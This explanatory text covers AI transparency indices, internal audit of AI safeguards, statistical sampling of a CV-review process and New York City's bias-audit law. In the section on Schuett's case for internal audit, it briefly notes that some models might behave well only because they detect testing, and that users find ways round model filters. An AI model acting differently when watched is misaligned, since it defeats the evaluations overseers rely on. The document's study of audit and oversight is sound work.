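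New indicators explain an unknown part of the remaining six points of the fall. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set out a plan to adjust the indicators as the field changed, but this first happened in 2025. Stanford (2025) noted the change in criteria when it reported the fall. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and only nine were unchanged. Many became stricter, but some became easier. For instance, a company now has to name only its five largest data sources instead of all of them. Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped writing their own reports, which usually contain information that outsiders can't find.

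Some companies, however, withdrew information. AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. In 2025 neither gave the equivalent information for its newer model, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. These examples show that secrecy grew in places, but not how much of the six points it accounts for. The 2025 average is still four points above that of 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's project web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

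There appears to be no 2026 edition yet. In November 2026, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a paper on what different groups need to know about generative AI, still relied on the 2025 scores. Wan and colleagues published a version dated 2026 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, but it is the 2025 edition again. Other researchers have started to reuse the indicators. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of them to 41 releases from 17 families of language models, to see what developers disclose from one release to the next. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of it. They wrote the 2025 indicators to match the EU's template, so a rise in scores would partly reflect compliance with that law.

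### When an indicator becomes a target

Once a manager's bonus or a company's reputation depends on an indicator, people find ways to improve the number without improving what it stands for. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The employer's recruiters can reach 100% on prompt review by clicking "confirm" without reading. Its web team can cut the number of successful appeals by moving the appeal form to a page that few people visit. The supplier can close the gap in error rates by making the AI worse for men. If the AI rejected 39% of suitable men, the same rate as for suitable women, the gap would disappear, but about 350 more suitable men would be rejected.

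The employer can make this harder by reading its indicators together. It should publish the error rate for each group as well as the gap, and check reviews that were done promptly against a second reading of the same CVs. It could also keep secret which cases will be re-checked until the reviews are finished.

Similar behaviour has been a problem for the transparency index. Under the old indicators, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". Since 2025 it has had to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. The researchers also gave companies sample answers for the first time, and IBM copied their format in nearly all of its answers. This suggests that a high score partly reflects skill at answering the questionnaire, although copying a format isn't cheating and IBM disclosed things that no other company did.

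Making an indicator a target has also done some good. At the end of 2024, most companies in the study of the White House commitments had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues say their index prompted some of these disclosures. The pressure worked because the index is meant to get companies to publish information, and a company can only get the point by doing so. If companies were scored on an indicator such as completed training, the pressure would mainly lead them to issue more certificates.

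This pressure seems to have limits. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

Stricter indicators are harder to game, but their scores can't be compared directly with those from earlier years. A reasonable compromise would be to score companies on both the old and new indicators in the year of the change. Readers could then see how much of any fall in scores came from the stricter indicators.

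### Shared benchmarks that developers rarely report

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models from different companies. Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results developers had reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since overtaken by newer models. On nine benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and coding, the developers reported 36 of 63 possible results. On nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI, they reported five of 63, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. Four of the seven models had no reported results on these nine.

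Stanford HAI cautions that this does not show neglect, because developers run their own tests for safety and bias. But outsiders can't use those tests to compare one model with another. Part of the difficulty is that fairness depends heavily on what a system is for. Incentives probably matter too. Wan and colleagues note that good results on ability help sell a model, while published results on risk could help people sue. In their index, 12 of 13 companies disclosed tests of ability, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorised answers.

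More reporting would help only if benchmark scores still differed enough to distinguish models. On HELM Safety, a collection of tests that includes one for social bias, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. If one CV screener used a model that scored 0.97 and another used a model that scored 0.95, the employer would have almost no reason to prefer the first. It would learn more by running both screeners on its own past applications and counting the suitable people each one rejected.

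## Internal audit: how a safeguard is tested from inside

The employer's figure of 98% for prompt reviews comes from the recruitment team's own log, and the team has good reason to want a high figure. Internal auditors are employees from outside the team who check such claims.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". In corporate governance, it is a permanent function that is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors on how well the company manages its risks. Elsewhere, it means any audit that an organisation's own staff carry out. Engineers who test a colleague's model before launch are doing internal audit only in this looser sense, and they may have no way to report problems to the board.

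### Who runs, oversees and audits a safeguard

The IIA's Three Lines Model divides responsibility for risk between three groups. In the CV example, they would be as follows.

| Line | In the CV example | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| First | The recruiters and the head of recruitment | Own the risk of unfair rejection, and design and run the review |
| Second | Risk and compliance staff | Offer expertise, monitor the review and challenge the recruitment team |
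| Third | Internal auditors | Give the board independent assurance and advice, without making management's decisions |

Reporting to the board helps auditors raise problems without undue influence, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). The board needs auditors because most of its members work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. Schuett explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. For example, if the employer's compliance manager reports that the CV review works, an auditor might add that the manager only counted clicks.

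The IIA reissued its Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks prefers the new description of the second line to the 2020 version, in which risk and compliance staff oversaw the first line. But Marks argues that the new one fits almost anyone who gives expert advice, and that some teams, such as information security, both run controls and advise on them.

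Many responsible-AI teams probably both write safeguards and monitor them. For example, if an employer's team wrote the procedure for reviewing rejected job applications and also monitors whether recruiters follow it, the team is partly checking its own work. An auditor can still use the team's monitoring reports, but should test them like any other claim by management.

Auditors can end up in the same position. When the head of internal audit takes on risk or compliance duties, the IIA calls for safeguards to protect the function's independence. In *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), the IIA tells boards that independence need not mean isolation, and cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals said the duties the two lines shared did not threaten independence. These professionals were partly judging their own independence, so the figure is not very reassuring.

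The IIA (2024) published its current guide to auditing AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, in September 2024. It covers governance, management and the internal audit function, and auditors can use it to identify AI risks and evaluate controls over data, algorithms and cybersecurity. It includes a short checklist, which the IIA advises auditors to adapt to their organisation. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* add questionnaires, including one that helps a board's audit committee judge whether the audit plan covers AI properly. Checklists and questionnaires are a sensible way to start, but an auditor who used nothing else would have done little more than ask people questions.

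### The five stages of Raji and colleagues

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at Google, sets out the best-known procedure for auditing an AI system from inside. The procedure calls for a team of employees to check a product against the company's own ethical principles before launch, while the company can still change or abandon it. Ordinary quality checks do not do this, because a system can be reliable and still harm people.

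The audit has five stages, each with its own documents.

| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors clarify the system's purpose and ask who could come to harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment; the product team's requirements and stated principles |
| Mapping | Auditors find out who built what, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved; overview of the system; review of earlier design records; interview findings |
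| Artifact collection | Auditors gather the records that development should have produced | Checklist; model cards, which describe a model's uses and performance; datasheets, which describe its training data |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they listed | Test results; chart ranking each ethical risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | Final risk analysis; plan for repairs; design history file; summary report |

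Auditors start the list of possible failures during mapping, use it to decide what to test, and update it with the results. To make the list, they use a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team works out in advance how a design could fail and what would follow.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented consultancy, Company X. One of its two clients wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

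During scoping, the photo booth looks almost harmless, since the worst outcome seems to be an unhappy customer. A mistake by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family. During mapping, auditors find that the booth may not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common. For the screening tool, they list false alarms, which overwhelm staff and may separate families that could have recovered, and missed cases, which leave children in danger.

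Artifact collection shows that only 22% of the faces in the smile detector's training data belong to people over 46. In testing, the auditors would give the detector images designed to confuse it, and it performs worse for some under-represented groups. They would also try the child-abuse screening tool on varied family profiles to see whether it had learned biased associations with race or poverty. In the reflection stage, Company X could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off by default, and then go ahead. It might pause or cancel the screening tool.

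The photo booth is the more instructive case because few people would have thought it needed an ethics audit. But Company X is fictional, so the example shows how the procedure should work, not that real auditors would find these problems. Raji and colleagues also leave two hard decisions to the organisation: which systems to audit, and how close the results for different groups must be. Auditors may write missing records themselves, which is practical but means they partly review their own work.

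The larger gap for the CV employer is that the five stages assess a system as it stands at the time of the audit, mainly before launch. An auditor could use them to show that a human review is needed and well designed, but would have to test the safeguard in use to find out whether recruiters are still reading the CVs in November.

### Testing the review of rejected CVs

The employer claims that a recruiter reads every CV before the company rejects it. An internal auditor could test this in seven steps.

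1. Define the population: list every rejection the employer sent during the year.
2. Define a failure: decide, before looking at any cases, what would count as a missing or inadequate review.
3. Draw a sample: pick cases at random from the whole list.
4. Inspect the records: check each case against the definition.
5. Re-perform the review: have a second recruiter read the same CVs without knowing the first decision.
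6. Rate the finding: judge how serious the problem is and what caused it.
7. Follow up: test again once the recruitment team says it has fixed the problem.

The choice of list in step 1 can decide the result. A candidate whom nobody reviewed will not be in the review log. In the earlier example, the log had 8,000 entries, while the mail server had sent 9,100 rejections. An auditor could check every entry in the log and never come across the 1,100 rejections missing from it. A random sample of 25 rejections from the mail server would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

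For step 2, the auditor might count a case as a failure if the log shows no review before the rejection went out, the reviewer was untrained or never opened the CV, or the recorded reason is unrelated to the CV. A missing record should also count as a failure, because otherwise the recruitment team could improve its result by losing records.

### What 25 clean cases can show

Suppose the employer has closed the gap between the log and the mail server, so the auditor now has 8,000 rejections to test. The auditor inspects 25 at random and finds no failures. A sample that small can easily miss a fairly common problem.

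If a share *p* of all reviews are failures, the chance that one random case is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 5%, 25 cases would all be clean 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ = 0.28). The auditor therefore can't rule out a rate of 5%. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, auditors set the chance of getting one at 5% and solve for *p*:

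(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 25 cases, the 95% upper bound, *p*, is 11.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample of 25 would occur less than one time in 20.

| Clean cases, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow among 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 900 |
| 59 | 5.0% | about 400 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 80 |

The bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean cases. The 11% figure means that 25 cases are too few to rule out 900 failures, not that 11% of the reviews failed. The true rate could be zero. The size of the population makes almost no difference, so an employer with 80,000 rejections would also need about 59 clean cases to get the bound down to 5%.

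If one of the 59 cases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5% to 7.8%. Keeping it at 5% with one failure would have required 93 cases. The auditor should set the sample size and the rule for passing before testing, because adding cases only after a failure gives the safeguard a second chance to pass.

The bound also covers only the average, and failures often cluster. Suppose one of the employer's ten recruiters handles a tenth of the rejections and clicks "confirm" on all of them without reading them. A random sample of 25 would include none of this recruiter's cases 7% of the time, and one or two cases might not reveal the pattern. The auditor could therefore add some cases from each recruiter and from the busiest weeks, and report them separately from the random sample.

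### When a logged review is empty

This arithmetic depends on how the auditor defines a failure. If the auditor checks only for a name and a time beside each rejection, 59 clean cases show that recruiters nearly always clicked the button, but not whether anyone read the CVs.

Re-performance is a better test of whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. When two recruiters re-read rejected CVs in the earlier example, they judged that about 5% of the rejected men and 12% of the rejected women were suitable. At those rates, the same 59 rejections could pass the log test perfectly and still include about five people whom the employer should probably have interviewed. Honest disagreement between recruiters would not easily explain why the original reviewers overturned only 0.5% of the AI's rejections.

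Software can also check all 8,000 entries for signs that reviewers approved decisions without properly checking them. A recruiter who confirmed 300 rejections in four hours spent an average of at most 48 seconds on each, when a proper check takes about five minutes. Review time alone doesn't prove whether the recruiter was careful, because some rejections are easy to confirm, such as when an applicant lacks a legally required licence, and a recruiter can leave a CV open while doing something else. The auditor could add a few invented applications from clearly suitable people, mark them for rejection, and see how many of those rejections the reviewers overturn. Researchers use a similar method in experiments on human reviewers.

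When auditors rate the finding, they need to identify its cause as well as its size. Suppose the staff rota allows 200 hours a year for reviewing 8,000 rejections, or 90 seconds each, when proper reviews would take about 670 hours in total. The recruiters could not have done the work as described, so the fault lies in the safeguard's design, and reminding them to read carefully would not fix it. Either the head of recruitment needs to find more hours, or the employer needs to stop promising that someone reads every CV.

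The follow-up should use only cases from after the change. If the new rota starts in April, a sample from the whole year would mix old reviews with new ones. To show that the failure rate is now below 5%, an auditor needs about 59 clean cases from April onwards. The auditor should repeat both the log check and the second reading. If the recruitment team does nothing, the head of internal audit can take the matter to the board.

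### What happened at AstraZeneca

Few researchers have been able to watch a company audit its AI. For *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing* (2022), Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an audit of its AI against ethical principles.

Earlier research on such audits focused on metrics and ways to display results. At AstraZeneca, the main difficulties were ones also found in other kinds of corporate governance. The company had to get decentralised units to apply the same standards, decide what the audit should cover, explain it to staff and persuade them to change how they worked, and find a way to measure outcomes.

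This suggests that better fairness metrics would not solve the CV employer's main problems. If its subsidiaries each choose their own screening software, an audit at head office may not cover how most applicants are screened. The difficulty of measuring outcomes is more worrying, because a company can complete an ethics audit without learning whether anyone is better off. AstraZeneca is also only one company, and it was willing to let researchers in, which companies with more to hide would probably have refused to do.

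Other kinds of internal audit have been studied more, with mostly encouraging results. Schuett cites research that links internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, and a 2012 study that found internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. These links do not prove that the auditors made the difference, because well-run companies may have both good auditors and good controls. Managers also have more reason to act on findings about fraud and security breaches, which cost the company money, than on findings about harm to rejected applicants.

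Schuett also draws on a study by Merhout and Havelka, who named six conditions for a successful internal IT audit: a clear method, enough time, support from senior management, quick and honest answers from the people being audited, help in adapting when the organisation changes, and a clear scope. Several of these overlap with what AstraZeneca found difficult.

### How many audit teams cover AI

Loupe reported in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit* (November 2026) that 77% of internal audit functions included AI assessments in their audit plans, while 90% used AI themselves. These assessments can differ greatly, since an auditor who spends an afternoon reading the AI policy and one who re-reads 59 rejected CVs could both count as covering AI.

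Internal auditors' confidence in auditing AI is much lower than their coverage of it. Optro's *Focus on the future 2026* survey found that only 28% of audit leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. It also found that 63% of organisations had not defined a formal governance framework for AI risk or how much of that risk they would accept. Without these, auditors have few criteria to test against. Optro sells audit software to the people it surveyed, so it gains if they feel behind, but they had little reason to understate their own teams' abilities. *More Internal Audit Teams Are Embracing AI* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a newer Optro report that also found growing concern that the profession is falling behind.

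The IIA's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), a survey of chief auditors conducted between October and December 2025, is better evidence on whether teams have the staff for this work. The Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* reports that 18% of the 373 respondents said their staff had shrunk in 2025, up from 11% a year earlier and close to the 19% recorded in 2009, during the financial crisis. Many teams have therefore taken on AI with fewer people, so they are more likely to rely on quick interviews and checklists than on slower re-performance.

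### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett argues that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, need internal audit in the strict sense of a function that reports to the board. Most listed companies already assign responsibilities along the three lines. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function, based on public information. Schuett gives three things that such a function could do as the basis for the argument.

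The most important purpose of an internal audit is to find weaknesses in how a developer manages risk. The people who build a model often test it too, and they have strong incentives to release it quickly. They may leave out a test, play down a worrying result, or assume that a model which behaves well in the laboratory will do so elsewhere. Some models might behave well only because they can tell that they are being tested. Developers commit in their safety frameworks to pause if safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Internal auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether a developer is following its framework in substance or only completing the paperwork.

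Internal audit would also give the board a source of information other than the executives. Schuett's example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld important information. Schuett admits it is hard to know whether auditors would have changed anything, but boards that have to approve safety decisions need reliable information about them.

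Finally, whistleblowers could contact auditors, whom they might trust more than a manager. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a usual role for internal audit, but it would have suited the former ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues who left for fear of becoming an unprotected whistleblower.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires developers who sign it to assign responsibility for providing assurance about how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it does not require an internal audit function. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that assurance at these companies went beyond narrow technical questions to cover governance or compliance with their safety frameworks.

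Gomez and colleagues also describe what the auditors could examine. Auditing the model itself, for example by checking whether its filters reliably block harmful answers, gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but the results soon go out of date as users find new ways round the filters. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay valid for longer, and audits of governance, such as who can stop a release, stay valid longest. Major models were coming out about every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once a year could miss three releases between visits.

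### Access and speed against independence

Internal auditors' main advantage is access. Raji and colleagues point out that outside auditors can often see only what a model produces, because companies protect training data and earlier versions as trade secrets. Internal auditors can examine both before launch.

Early checks slow the company down. Raji and colleagues accept this and call the audit process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Schuett notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and that auditors could well have found flaws that added weeks or months. The argument for accepting such delays is that haste can cost more. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This argument is good for errors that embarrass a company in public, but weaker for CV screening, where the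 harm from an error falls on rejected candidates.

Dependence on management is harder to deal with. Senior managers can influence auditors informally, even when the auditors formally report directly to the board. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards. That helps, but outside auditors also depend on the company if it pays them.

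Even a fully independent internal auditor would still work for the board, whose interests may differ from those of the people affected. If the directors learn that the AI rejects 39% of suitable women, they may decide that the legal risk is small and that fixing the problem can wait, even though the auditor did everything right. This is probably the strongest reason for Schuett's view that regulation will eventually be necessary, since a company can learn from a voluntary internal audit that it is harming outsiders and still choose not to act.

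Few people have skills in both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, and using AI to help with the work. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists, with access to the most sensitive information limited to those who need it. The shortage matters less for the CV review, because counting emails, drawing a sample and re-reading CVs take patience and an experienced recruiter, but hardly any knowledge of machine learning. The auditor would still need a specialist to find out why the AI rejects more suitable women than suitable men.

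Confidentiality limits what an internal audit can prove to outsiders. Companies have fair reasons for it, since staff may speak more freely if their words stay inside the company, and a report on weak security could help a thief. Raji and colleagues reply that internal audits produce documents that outside auditors can later use, and sometimes information for users. But outsiders see these only if the company shares them, and it has little reason to share unfavourable ones.

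The employer could publish part of the result without exposing anyone. It could say which rejections the auditors sampled, how many they sampled, what counted as a failure, how many failed, and when they will test again. "Our internal auditors found the review effective" is of little use to a candidate, because the auditors might have checked only 25 clicks in a log. A candidate would find it far more useful to read "They checked 59 random rejections; all had a recorded review, but a second recruiter would have passed five of the candidates", though the employer would be much less comfortable publishing that.

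## What published bias audits show: New York City's hiring law

Outsiders rarely learn what a company's internal auditors find, but New York City has tried to make the results of some audits public. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems. Two research teams and the state's auditors have since examined how the law works, so it is probably the best-studied case of a compulsory AI ethics audit.

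### What employers must do

The law applies to jobs at an office in the city, even part time, and to remote jobs attached to one. It covers tools that screen applicants at any stage, but only if they substantially assist or replace human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this condition narrowly. A tool meets it only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that staff reached in another way.

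If the employer that screens CVs were in New York, it could argue that the law does not cover it, because a recruiter reads every rejected CV and the AI's verdict is only one factor. But in the employer's own log, recruiters overturn only 40 of 8,000 rejections, which suggests that the verdict carries more weight than that. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody has to approve its decision.

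An employer that the law covers has three duties:

- An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it started using the tool.
- It must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, though the employer doesn't have to offer one. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. The city has no list of approved auditors.

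Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. It requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still be breaking laws against discrimination. A different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination laws.

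### How to read an impact ratio

The audit is based on two figures. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool lets through. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

This result is exactly at the four-fifths (0.8) threshold set out in federal guidelines from 1978. Under those guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts one group at a disadvantage. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below it does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

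With so few applicants, the ratio doesn't even settle which side of 0.8 the tool is on. Statisticians usually work out the margin of error on the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance would move the result from one sample to the next, is:

√(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = 0.158

Multiplying and dividing 0.8 by e^(1.96 × 0.158) gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with a tool that falls far short of the threshold and with one that slightly favours women. The CV employer's estimate is much more precise. Its AI passes 1,200 of 5,000 men and 800 of 5,000 women, a ratio of 0.67 with an interval of 0.62 to 0.72.

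New York's rules do not require auditors to publish confidence intervals, even though many groups are small. An auditor must report 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations of the two. In one of the department's worked examples, 7 of 17 Native American women are selected, and their ratio is 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such erratic figures but often leaves the smallest groups with no result.

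Some tools give applicants a score instead of passing or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap if the employer selects fewer than half of applicants. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's scoring rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 140 men and 60 women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.43.

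### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job applicant might. Wright and colleagues gave them up to 30 minutes for each employer and checked the students' findings. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 had published a notice, including 11 that had published both.

The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but the study can't show how many of these employers were breaking the law. Some may use no automated tool, may have decided that their tool falls outside the law's definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. Others may have posted an audit where the students didn't look, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so outsiders can't tell a violation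 from a case the law doesn't cover. A missing audit therefore doesn't show whether a particular employer complied, and no one can calculate an overall compliance rate without knowing how many employers should have published audits.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but did not use them for jobs in New York, in order to comply. Another employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

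Across 13 different published audit reports, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Employers have a financial reason to do this. The fine for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day, so a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. Publishing a low ratio could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. It did not answer the researchers' questions. It may have stopped using the tool, in which case it did nothing wrong by removing the report.

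The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. The search took place a few months after enforcement began, when some employers may not yet have complied.

### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every bias audit that employers, suppliers or auditors had published by early November 2024. There was no central register, so they spent hundreds of hours on careers pages, privacy policies, auditors' websites and search engines. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit.

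Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 were followed by one in 2024. The employers behind the other 12 may have missed the annual deadline or stopped using the tool, and outsiders again can't tell which.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. A gap like the CV employer's would therefore have been unusual.

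Most of the difference between the 53% and the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386 may come from what the researchers counted. If 2% of ratios are low and randomly scattered, about four in ten audits with 23 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. The later collection was also larger. The law compares every group with whichever group did best, so with small groups some ratios will fall below 0.8 by chance even if the tool is fair. The 53% therefore does not mean that half the tools discriminate.

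Basic mistakes also make the audits harder to trust. By the city's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did, mostly because the auditor had compared groups with a group that wasn't the most selected. In some tables, the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants beside it. For 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find when the employer first used the tool, a date the law requires employers to publish.

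Some suppliers and auditors nevertheless made sweeping claims. One supplier wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

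### When applicants' sex or race is unknown

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to infer them, for example from names. Auditors must report how many people they leave out for this reason. They left people out in 83% of the audits, and in several they left out far more people than they counted.

To see how much this could matter, go back to the 100 men and 100 women and add 50 applicants of unknown sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest ratio a group could have by making different assumptions about such people, while leaving the other groups' rates unchanged. Their method gives these results for the women:

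| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are women and none got through | 40 of 150 | 0.53 |
| All are women and all got through | 90 of 150 | 1.20 |
| Half are women and none of these got through | 40 of 125 | 0.64 |
| Half are women and all of these got through | 65 of 125 | 1.04 |

Among the published audits, 70% of impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if everyone whose sex or race is unknown belonged to the group being measured. The share would drop to 28% if these people had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest. Both figures are worst cases because they assume that none of the group's members with missing data were selected.

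The researchers admit that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. Based on earlier research, they also doubt that the missing applicants mirror the known ones. The truth for most audits probably lies between these two assumptions. A published ratio of 0.85 is much weaker evidence than it looks when thousands of people are missing.

Employers could narrow the range by also publishing how many applicants in the unknown category were selected, a number they already have. If 20 of the 50 were selected, the lowest possible ratio in the example would rise from 0.53 to 0.62 and the highest would fall from 1.20 to 1.00.

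### Other employers' data and invented data

An employer can rely on an audit that combines its data with those of other employers using the same tool, even if they were hiring for quite different jobs. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit that includes none of its own data. Combining data helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful result, but it can hide a problem.

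Suppose the CV employer's supplier pools data from ten employers of equal size. The tool passes 24% of men at all ten. It passes 16% of women at the CV employer and 23% at the other nine. The pooled rate for women is 22.3%, so all ten employers can publish a ratio of 0.93, including the CV employer, whose own ratio is 0.67. Such differences are plausible because employers set different cut-off scores and attract different applicants.

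In the real audits, Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. They found what appeared to be the same results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had each posted on tools from the supplier HireVue. The rules allow pooling data from several employers, so this may have been legal, but an applicant to one of these companies could easily have mistaken the figures for that company's own.

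If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The department has set no standards for statistical significance or test data. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and for another 9% the researchers couldn't identify the kind of data. Some audits used random numbers as the applicants' scores. Random scores come out roughly equal for every group, however the tool would have scored real CVs, so they provide no evidence about the tool.

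The department says employers that do not collect applicants' sex or race can also use test data. An employer that suspects its tool is biased therefore has a reason not to collect this information.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement of its hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. Its staff made test calls, interviewed officials and repeated some of the city's checks. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the findings. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement, but two law firms describe the findings similarly.

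The city relied on complaints, and according to Hoodline (2026) it received only two about these tools in the whole period. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about, and those who did try to complain might not have got through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

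The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Internal auditors call this kind of repeat check re-performance, and it showed that the original check was weak. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

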